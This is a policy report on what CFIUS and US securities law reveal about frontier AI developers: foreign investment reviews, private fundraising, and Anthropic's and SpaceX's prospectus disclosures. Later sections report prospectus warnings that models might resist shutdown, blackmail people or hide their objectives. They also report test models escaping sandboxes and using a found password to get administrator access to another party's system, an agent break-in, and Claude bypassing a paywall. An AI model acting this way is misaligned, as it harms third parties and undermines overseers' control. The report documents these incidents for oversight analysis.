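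CFIUS may also learn about some investors before they make a deal. In 2025 the Treasury began a trial program to collect detailed information in advance from foreign investors who want faster reviews. A sovereign fund that invests in several developers would be an obvious candidate. Officials could learn a lot about the fund's owners and partners through the program, but nothing about the developers.

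### The AI cases

By law, CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that anyone filed. The public therefore learns about its AI cases from companies and journalists. The two best-documented cases involve chip companies, and the review status of the large foreign stakes in frontier developers is unknown.

**G42 and Cerebras.** Cerebras is a California company that makes unusually large AI chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, agreed to buy shares in it and was also its biggest customer, accounting for 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. Cerebras disclosed in its September 2024 prospectus that the two companies had reported the investment to CFIUS. They had since changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and they asked to withdraw the notice because they thought CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. Cerebras's plan to list its shares stalled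 while the matter was unresolved. At the end of March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

Prosperity7 is a venture capital fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In early 2022 it led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a Californian chip startup that Sam Altman had also backed. Bloomberg reported in November 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, that the US government had forced Prosperity7 to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. If that is right, CFIUS acted only after the investment had closed, and the sale could not take back any technical information the fund had already seen.

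According to Semafor, the Gulf investor MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, has invested in xAI. None of the three frontier developers appears to have said whether it filed with CFIUS, or what the investors received besides shares.

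The Qatari fund took part in Anthropic's funding round of September 2025, but CFIUS's annual report lists no notices and only one declaration from Qatari investors that year. That declaration might have been for Anthropic or for a different business. The parties could also have filed in 2026 or under another country's name, or they may not have filed at all. The figures for the Emirates are even less informative, because any of the 18 notices and six declarations from investors there in 2025 could have involved an AI developer.

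SoftBank said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. A voting stake of that size would be too large for the exemption for small passive holdings, but it would not necessarily give SoftBank control. CFIUS's power to review the investment would depend on the rights attached to the shares. Japanese investors filed more declarations in 2025 than investors from any other country, so a filing would not have been unusual, but neither company appears to have announced one.

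| Investment | Is a CFIUS review public? |
|---|---|
| G42 in Cerebras | Confirmed by Cerebras, which announced clearance in March 2025 |
| Prosperity7 in Rain AI | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |
| MGX in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Unknown |
| Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic and xAI | Unknown |
| HUMAIN in xAI | Unknown |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | Unknown |

An official with access to CFIUS files could settle the unknown cases in minutes. Everyone else can check a listed developer's prospectus, which may name its largest foreign shareholders but will not necessarily describe a CFIUS review.

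### Do investors give up rights to avoid review?

The rules make this attractive to both sides. A sovereign fund that mainly wants to profit from AI can give up the observer seat, keep all its shares and avoid months of questions about its owners, while the developer avoids an examination of its security. Cerebras and G42 changed their deal in this way and explained why. When the failed crypto exchange FTX's stake in Anthropic was sold in 2024, the buyers reportedly included an Abu Dhabi state investor, and those shares carried no votes.

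It is less clear that this is a failure of the law. An investor without board access, technical information or influence over decisions is much less useful to a foreign intelligence service. If the threat of a review persuades funds to accept such terms, CFIUS has reduced the risk without having to review the investment. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) confronts Anthropic over wanting to keep AI away from repressive governments while being partly owned by Abu Dhabi. That is a serious moral objection, but ownership alone does not give Abu Dhabi a copy of the model weights.

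However, the rules miss informal influence. A developer that hopes to raise another $20 billion from a fund next year has good reason to listen to that fund, whatever rights the shareholder agreement grants. The fund may also have influence that doesn't come from its shares, because it is a customer or belongs to a government that is offering land and electricity for data centers. Cerebras was an extreme case. Almost all its revenue came from G42, so it could not have treated G42 as just another shareholder.

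CFIUS also learns less when foreign investors give up rights. If it has no jurisdiction, it cannot require the developer to submit its cybersecurity plan or sign a mitigation agreement. Officials may still learn the terms of the deal by making an inquiry, but they will not get the technical detail that a full notice would bring. CFIUS therefore learns the least from the safest foreign investments. This would not matter if its only job were to stop dangerous investments, but it matters a lot if security officials are counting on it for information about developers.

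The Cerebras case also suggests that investors can't rely on giving up rights to avoid CFIUS review. The companies argued that CFIUS had lost its jurisdiction, but still waited about six more months for clearance. An investor who wants certainty may decide that filing is quicker.

### Why CFIUS never sees a developer funded at home

CFIUS has nothing to review if a developer takes no foreign money, however dangerous its models are. Microsoft got a board observer at OpenAI through its investment, but CFIUS could not review the deal because Microsoft is American. A foreign company that bought a far smaller stake with the right to a board observer could have faced a full review.

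CFIUS has no reason to ask how Google or Meta protects its model weights, because both companies pay for their models mostly out of their own revenue, and foreigners who buy a few of their shares on the stock market do not get inside access. CFIUS may now learn less about Anthropic too. As a private company, Anthropic raised money in large, negotiated rounds, and each new foreign investor could ask for special rights. A listed company can instead sell shares to the public, with the same rights for every buyer.

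Foreign access can also occur without any investment in an American company. A foreign engineer might use a restricted model as a customer or work for the developer. A developer might store a copy of a model's weights in a data center abroad. The Commerce Department may be able to restrict some of this through export controls, but CFIUS can act only if the access is connected to a covered transaction.

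As a rather perverse result, CFIUS can learn almost nothing about a company that is careful about foreign influence, which the committee is meant to guard against. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. While it refused, it gave CFIUS less reason to look at it than a developer that welcomed foreign investors onto its board.

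An investor can talk to the government without a CFIUS review. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities in June, and that Amazon reported this to the White House. The export directive followed. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but CFIUS could not have used that investment as a reason to ask what Amazon knew, because Amazon is American.

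## What must a privately held AI company disclose under securities law?

What a private AI developer must disclose under securities law depends mostly on how it sells its shares. A company that sells only to institutions and wealthy people can raise almost any amount without publishing its accounts, its risks or its shareholders' names. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in 2026, according to Exame. Private developers still may not lie to their investors, and the SEC can subpoena their records if it has some reason to suspect a violation.

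### Raising billions without a prospectus

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register its shares before selling them, unless an exemption applies. Private companies usually rely on Regulation D, which the SEC adopted in 1982 largely to help small businesses raise money. Rule 506(b) lets a company raise an unlimited sum from any number of "accredited" investors as long as it does not advertise the offer. Accredited investors include most large institutions, and individuals who earn more than $200,000 a year or are worth more than $1 million, not counting their home. The company can also sell to up to 35 other people who understand the risks. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must verify that they are.

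A company that sells securities only to accredited investors doesn't have to give them any particular information. The reasoning goes back to *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), in which the Supreme Court held that registration protects people who cannot "fend for themselves". A fund about to invest a billion dollars can usually demand whatever information it wants, and the contract can include the warnings that a prospectus would otherwise contain. For example, Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) warned people who held OpenAI equity through Aestas that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

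The exemption has no upper limit, so the largest AI companies can use it as easily as a startup. xAI raised $20 billion privately in January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion only days before it sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus.

### What Form D contains

A company that uses Regulation D has to file a short notice called Form D within 15 days of its first sale. The public can read it on the SEC's website. It covers:

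- the company's name, address, and state and year of incorporation;
- its directors, executive officers and promoters;
- its industry and a broad range for its revenue, which it may decline to give;
- the exemption it is using, the type of security and the smallest investment it will accept from an outsider;
- the amount on offer, the amount sold so far and the amount remaining;
- the number of investors, and how many of them are not accredited;
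- sales commissions, and any proceeds that will go to the company's own directors and officers.

xAI filed one on 5 December 2024 for a round of about $6 billion. The SEC's index page for xAI's *Form D* (2024) lists a single document of about seven kilobytes, filed under Rule 506(b) by a Nevada company with an address in Palo Alto. The form gave the number of investors as 97 and the smallest investment as $77,593, but named none of the investors, according to OODA Loop's *xAI Valuation Reaches Over $40 Billion After $6 Billion Funding Round*. xAI later announced that they included MGX of Abu Dhabi and Qatar's sovereign fund. So an official interested in foreign ownership would have learned more from the company's publicity than from its legal filing. The same was true of the January 2026 round, in which xAI itself named both funds, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s xAI raises US$20bil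 in Nvidia-backed funding round* (2026).

Form D does not require companies to disclose anything about their models, training runs, computing power, incidents or protection of weights. Even its financial figures can mislead. xAI's first form, in December 2023, showed that the company had sold $134.7 million of a planned $1 billion in equity, with $865.3 million left to sell (CoinDesk's *Elon Musk-Backed X.AI Files With SEC to Raise Up to $1B* (2023)). But the form also mentioned a binding agreement to sell the remainder, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* took as a sign that xAI might already have the full amount.

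In 2024 xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion in its second large round, but its Form D showed sales of a little over $5 billion. The gap might be a sign of weak demand, as The Deep Dive's *Did xAI's Fundraising Fall Short?* suggested, or it might reflect timing, since a company files the form soon after its first sale, when other investors may not have paid yet.

Some companies avoid filing Form D by relying directly on the Securities Act's general exemption for private sales. Others file under names few people would think to search for. *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*, Domdomegg's chart of OpenAI's affiliates, cites a Form D from Aestas Management Company, whose "executive officer" was another company, OpenAI GP.

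### When must a private company register anyway?

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a private company to register and start public reporting if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 holders of record of one class of shares or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. The company has 120 days from that date to register. A developer that passed the limit in January 2026 and was still above it at the end of its financial year on 31 December would have until the end of April 2027.

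Every frontier developer far exceeds the asset threshold, so whether the requirement applies depends on the number of holders. Three features of how holders are counted make it fairly easy for a large AI company to stay below the limit.

Since 2012, people who received their shares as pay in an exempt transaction have not counted toward the limit of 2,000 holders. Before then, they counted, and the limit was 500 holders in total, which helped push Google and Facebook toward going public. OpenAI can therefore pay thousands of engineers in shares without getting closer to the limit.

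An outsider who buys shares from an employee does count toward the number of shareholders, so a company has a reason to control those sales. Smalera reported in a newsletter from Augment, a marketplace for private shares, that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of stock in August 2026. OpenAI bought all of it with its own cash, which let them cash out without adding shareholders.

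A holder "of record" is normally whoever appears on the company's list of shareholders, and a pooled fund appears there once however many people have put money into it. The investment platform Republic has offered access to OpenAI through two such funds. Its investors buy into one managed by Forma Capital, which invests in another managed by Magnetar Capital. OpenAI's shareholder list might show only the Magnetar fund.

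OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks in 2026. If 3,000 people had each bought $1 million of shares in their own names, the company would have passed the limit in one round. Banks typically pool such clients in a fund, so the same money may have added only a handful of holders. The SEC's rules let it count the investors behind an arrangement individually if the company knows the arrangement exists mainly to avoid the limit, but a fund usually has other plausible purposes, such as spreading fees and paperwork.

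**Large minimum investments.** A company that raises $20 billion from 100 institutions has used up only a twentieth of its allowance.

None of the leading developers appears to have published its number of holders while it was private, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them came to the limit. The limit is also a poor trigger for security purposes. It would apply to a small manufacturer with $11 million of assets and 2,000 shareholders, but not to the developer of the world's most capable model if that developer had too few shareholders.

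### Fraud law still applies

The main ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private sales as well as public ones. A company may not make a false statement about a material fact, or tell a misleading half-truth, in connection with selling its shares. The SEC has used the rule against private companies that exaggerated their technology. In 2018 it charged the blood-testing company Theranos with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its machines. In 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when overseas workers completed most of them.

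SEC staff need a formal order before they can subpoena documents and testimony, and since March 2025 the commissioners have had to vote to approve one. The SEC can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. In principle, these powers could get the SEC almost anything a security official would want. For example, if a developer had told investors that its model weights were secure, the SEC could demand the records of a theft.

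But fraud law mostly punishes what a company says. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A private developer with no duty to report publicly can therefore often keep quiet about an incident, provided it hasn't told investors anything that the incident contradicts. OpenAI was raising money in the autumn of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investors surely asked about the break-in, and the SEC could investigate if OpenAI's answers were false, but the public would still not see those answers.

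The SEC investigated OpenAI after the company's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors. The agency had subpoenaed the company in December, was examining Altman's internal communications, and had asked some senior figures to preserve documents.

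The OpenAI inquiry is the best example so far of the SEC using its powers on a private frontier developer. The SEC moved fast, issuing a subpoena about a month after the firing, but it was responding to a dispute that had been on front pages around the world. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the firing was not caused by concerns about product safety, security or statements to investors. That weakens the suspicion behind the inquiry, but OpenAI commissioned the review and wrote the summary itself. The SEC does not appear to have brought charges or announced that it had closed the case, so the public does not know what it learned.

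### Can employees go to the SEC?

An employee may know about a problem long before an investigator would think to ask about it. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone, including a privately held company, from obstructing a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency.

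In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to a whistleblower award. They asked the SEC to review the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure paperwork.

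The SEC has not announced a penalty or any other outcome, though it had a recent precedent for imposing a penalty. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. A fine that size would matter little to a frontier developer, but an order to rewrite its contracts and notify former staff might bring in more information than the fine.

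The legal protection has a large gap for AI workers. It covers reports about possible violations of securities law, and weak safeguards for model weights don't violate that law unless the company has misled investors about them. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the strongest protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who warned only a manager or the Defense Department might have to rely on other laws.

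### What listed partners reveal

Some of OpenAI's finances have become public because it has publicly traded investors. Microsoft has to include its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own accounts, and the sums are now too large to combine with other items in a general category.

| Company | What it reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion | Quarter to September 2025 |
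| Microsoft | OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue | End of December 2025 |
| Amazon | A pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments | Quarter to September 2025 |
| Alphabet | A gain of about $8 billion on a private company that it did not name, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic | Quarter to March 2025 |

The first figure allows a rough estimate of OpenAI's loss. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company after its reorganization in October 2025. If its share of the losses was similar in the preceding quarter, OpenAI lost around $11.5 billion in three months. Fortune (2026) later described leaked accounts that showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a net loss can include accounting charges that an operating loss leaves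 out. Still, multiplying the quarterly estimate by four would have given $46 billion, more than twice the operating loss in the leaked accounts.

Microsoft's contract figure is more useful to a security official. It implies that OpenAI had committed to spend about $280 billion with Microsoft, which gives an idea of how much computing power OpenAI planned to use. Like the contracts that the FTC collected for its partnerships study, the figure doesn't separate training from serving customers.

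Partners report gains and losses on their investments because these affect their own shareholders. They have no reason to describe OpenAI's safety tests, and Microsoft would not have to disclose a serious incident at OpenAI, even if it knew about it, if the effect on Microsoft was small. The information available also depends on which public companies have invested in a developer. According to Caproasia, Amazon and Nvidia agreed in early 2026 to invest $50 billion and $30 billion in OpenAI, so their accounts may provide more information about it. If a developer is funded only by private investors, there would be no such accounts to consult.

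### OpenAI in December 2026

When OpenAI sent the SEC its draft prospectus in June, it had not decided when to list. The company explained in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while it was still private, but did not say which plans it meant.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that month that OpenAI's filing would probably be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares, so investors could compare the two. But OpenAI put off its listing to 2027, and its draft was apparently still confidential in early December, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading.

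In the meantime the company has kept raising private money, reportedly taking in $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). On 1 December it was still seeking up to $20 billion at the same valuation, after a larger round drew less investor interest than it had expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The $11 billion may be part of that total.

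The public follows this through leaks and the figures OpenAI chooses to release, which are hard to reconcile. The Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Axios had put it near $70 billion in late September, about $20 billion higher. Both relied on unnamed sources, and companies can define "annualized revenue" largely as they like. Since outsiders can't settle a disagreement that large about sales, which every investor cares about, they are unlikely to learn from the same leaks how OpenAI guards its model weights.

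SEC staff are better placed, because they can compare the draft with audited accounts and question the company about it. But they review it for what investors need, so they are more likely to ask OpenAI how it counts revenue than what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI must publish the filing and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, under an SEC rule described in Next Wave Wire's *Anthropic’s Soaring Valuation Puts $965 Billion Spin on OpenAI IPO Watch* (2026). If OpenAI abandoned the listing before publishing the drafts, they could stay confidential.

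## What became visible when AI developers listed their shares?

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, investors learned how much computing power it had agreed to buy, who controls the company, and that, to guard against theft, it had delayed training a new model. They learned much less about what its models can do. Securities law makes companies disclose facts that could cost shareholders money, which include only some of what a security official wants to know.

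### What a listed company has to report

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists most of what a listed company must disclose outside its financial statements. The company's prospectus and annual reports must include the material risks of owning its shares, and its quarterly reports must include any material changes to those risks. The SEC discourages generic warnings. A risk section longer than 15 pages must have a summary of no more than two pages.

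Companies must also describe material lawsuits, including any that they know a government agency is planning. Federal judges in New York have held that a company need not report an investigation under this rule until the agency makes clear that it is considering a case. A developer that receives a civil investigative demand from the FTC could therefore leave it out of the section on legal proceedings, though it might have to mention it elsewhere so that its risk warnings don't mislead investors. Anthropic did disclose the FTC's investigation.

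A company has to explain in each annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks, how its board supervises that work and what relevant expertise its managers have. An official could learn from this who is responsible for protecting model weights, but the company doesn't have to list its technical defenses. The requirement doesn't apply to a prospectus, so Anthropic and SpaceX should each make these disclosures for the first time in an annual report, by the end of March 2027.

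Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, a company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC sets no number of days. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its model weights, and concludes on Friday, 12 March that the theft is material. It must report the theft by Thursday, 18 March, 17 days after the discovery. The report has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the theft and its likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response.

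The rule suits a theft of weights much better than an escape by an AI agent. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event that jeopardizes the company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's network, the victim may have an incident to report, but the developer probably doesn't, at least under this item, because its own systems and data are unharmed.

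The SEC has been moving toward lighter requirements. In May 2025, banking associations asked it to repeal the four-day rule, arguing that companies should not have to publicize attacks they are still fighting. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, a software company it had accused of misleading investors about its security before Russian hackers compromised its product. In January 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on cutting back Regulation S-K. He also supports letting companies report their results twice a year instead of quarterly, which might mean officials get updates on a developer's computing commitments half as often.

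### How the courts weigh an unlikely disaster

Most of these duties depend on whether a fact is material, which is hard to judge for something that might never happen. The leading case is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, was holding merger talks while publicly denying them. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued because they had missed the higher price. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

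The Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and magnitude, in light of everything else the company is doing. A merger is so important to a small company that even a modest chance of one might matter to investors.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion finds a flaw in its safety controls and estimates a 1 percent chance that the flaw will cause an accident next year. The accident would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It would cost the public another $500 billion, and no one could recover any of that from the company.

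| | Loss to the company | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the accident happens | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Probability | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Does it count toward materiality? | Yes | No |

The developer should probably disclose the flaw, because a 1 percent chance of losing a fifth of the company would probably interest a reasonable investor. The expected loss of $200 million is only 0.2 percent of the company's value, but *Basic* does not require companies to multiply the probability of a loss by its size, and no particular expected loss is automatically material.

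The company would have to disclose the flaw because of its own $20 billion loss. If only the harm to the public changed, rising tenfold to $5 trillion, the legal analysis would be the same. If the company's loss fell to $50 million and the public still lost $500 billion, the company could probably choose not to disclose the flaw, provided the flaw didn't contradict anything it had said.

The test is what would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell the company's shares, and harm to the public lowers the value of those shares only if the company bears some of the loss. If a new liability law made the developer pay a tenth of the public's losses, the company's own loss would rise from $20 billion to $70 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once the company's loss reached $100 billion, any further harm would make no difference to them. Insurance might not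 cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Courts judge whether information is material by its importance to an investment in the company itself, even though investors are also members of the public and anyone with an index fund would suffer from a $500 billion disaster through their other holdings. Some shareholders do consider those wider losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh harm to outsiders when they make decisions, but the same securities-law definition of "material" applies to it as to any other company.

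Investors may also react to safety news in unexpected ways. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but the shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading proves little, but a lawyer predicting which safety facts investors will care about can't assume that they will see caution as bad news. No item on Form 8-K specifically covers a delay in training.

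### What SEC staff saw before the public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. SEC staff therefore had almost five months to read drafts and ask questions before investors could see the prospectus.

Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in all five confidential draft amendments it submitted, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The table was still blank in the October version, and Anthropic filled it in a week later. SEC staff could have asked for the figures separately, in letters that the company can request to keep confidential. The SEC publishes its side of the correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so outsiders may be able to read the staff's questions from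 about mid-December.

### What Anthropic said about its models

Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to prevent it. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It also said that some capabilities might be discovered only after a model's release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

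Readers of Anthropic's technical reports would have recognized most of this. In May 2025, the company had already described a model attempting blackmail in a test. Its reports on individual models also contain test results, but the prospectus apparently has none for dangerous capabilities. A security official who wanted to know how well a particular Claude model can hack would learn more from that model's technical report, which securities law does not require.

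Anthropic disclosed more about how it uses models internally, which the FTC's two studies found almost nothing about. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, compared with more than 80 percent the company had reported for May. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models.

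In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The policy is a safety framework that ties precautions to how capable the company's models have become. The warning means that these models might soon be speeding up the development of their successors enough to trigger extra precautions. The reworked FRONTIER Act would make developers report similar information, but Anthropic gave investors only a single warning, without the internal estimates behind it.

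### Incidents, misuse and theft

Anthropic described four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. One early model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

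NDTV's syndicated article *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these incidents previously undisclosed. That is probably mostly wrong, because Anthropic had announced three such break-ins in July and a fourth in September. The prospectus may have added details, such as the length of the sessions, but it did not name the organizations whose systems the models entered. Companies have good reason to disclose bad news before they sell shares, and the day before it published the prospectus, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get voter counts from the state of Georgia.

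On misuse, Anthropic cited a campaign it had detected in September 2025 and reported publicly that November, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic also admitted that how thoroughly it checks customers' identities depends on how they reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That admission is more useful to an official than the campaign, because a foreign customer whom Anthropic would refuse directly might get in through a channel with weaker checks. The published accounts of the filing don't identify the weakest channels, and Anthropic would be unwise to disclose them.

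Anthropic's most important disclosure about weights was that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November may be separate or an extension of this one. The FTC had never asked about the protection of weights in its studies, but Anthropic volunteered that its defenses were not yet good enough for its next model. It had a commercial reason to disclose this, because delaying a model delays revenue. Anthropic also listed the people it worries about, including foreign governments, employees under pressure to share secrets and job applicants who use false identities. It apparently did not describe the new safeguards or say whether anyone had tried to steal a model.

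### Nearly $900 billion of computing

By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The total was $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 and much of the rest spread over the years to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under agreements without a fixed price.

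These figures were largely new. In September Reuters had reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, but the periods are too different to compare directly. Anthropic also gave figures for individual suppliers. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. A Wall Street Journal report on an earlier draft, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, put Anthropic's commitments at $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

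Officials can learn something about timing from the payments. The $70.7 billion due within a year is almost ten times the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on computing capacity in 2025, so its capacity is likely to grow very quickly. Anthropic also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice. This costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, so Anthropic evidently needed chips quickly. The filing doesn't show whether it needed them for a training run or to meet customer demand, and the public didn't learn of the purchase until a month after the quarter ended.

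Anthropic was vague about training itself. It told investors that a run can take weeks or months, cost "many millions of dollars" and fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei's public 2024 estimate of nearly $1 billion per model was much more informative. The prospectus apparently contains no schedule of future runs. As a listed company, Anthropic may have to report a very large new supply contract within four business days, unless the contract counts as ordinary business.

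### Who owns Anthropic, and who runs it

Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so a foreign investor can't win control by buying shares on the stock market. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, and the founders' special share will eventually expire.

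Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies. Six are American and the seventh is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it depends on TSMC's factories for advanced chips, so one of its foreign shareholders is also a supplier it could not easily replace.

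A prospectus has to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. With Anthropic valued at around $1 trillion, that threshold is roughly $50 billion. The Gulf fund with a 3 percent stake in the earlier CFIUS example would not appear. Listing can also reveal smaller stakes, because investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares have to report their holdings to the SEC every quarter. Some sovereign funds, such as Saudi Arabia's, already do. The first reports to include Anthropic are due in February 2027. They will show ordinary listed shares but not unlisted non-voting ones. A fund that invested through an American manager may not appear under its own name.

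Anthropic also had to tell investors about its court fight over the Defense Department's supply-chain designation. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that, however the case ends, the dispute could damage its reputation and put off customers.

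### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so its prospectus had to cover rockets, satellite internet and AI. Risks took up 38 of its more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Most of SpaceX's revenue at the time came from businesses other than AI.

For a security official, the most useful fact in SpaceX's filing may be its computing contract with a competitor, Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX disclosed the contract long before Anthropic published its own prospectus. The contract suggests that SpaceX had more chips than it needed for xAI's own models, a hint about xAI's training plans that the company might not have offered directly. The newsletter found 999 filings made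 between 1 January and 17 July that mentioned Anthropic, while the company was still private.

SpaceX's size also makes an accident at xAI less likely to be material. In November SpaceX was worth just under $2 trillion, about twice as much as Anthropic, so a $20 billion loss would be about 1 percent of SpaceX's value and 2 percent of Anthropic's. The merger put xAI under the disclosure rules but also raised the threshold for what it has to disclose.

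### What other companies disclose about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, used keywords to find mentions of AI risks in five years of annual reports, more than 30,000 in total from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning such risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks. Mentions of harm to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks, were increasing, but many companies wrote in general terms or did not explain how they were reducing the risk.

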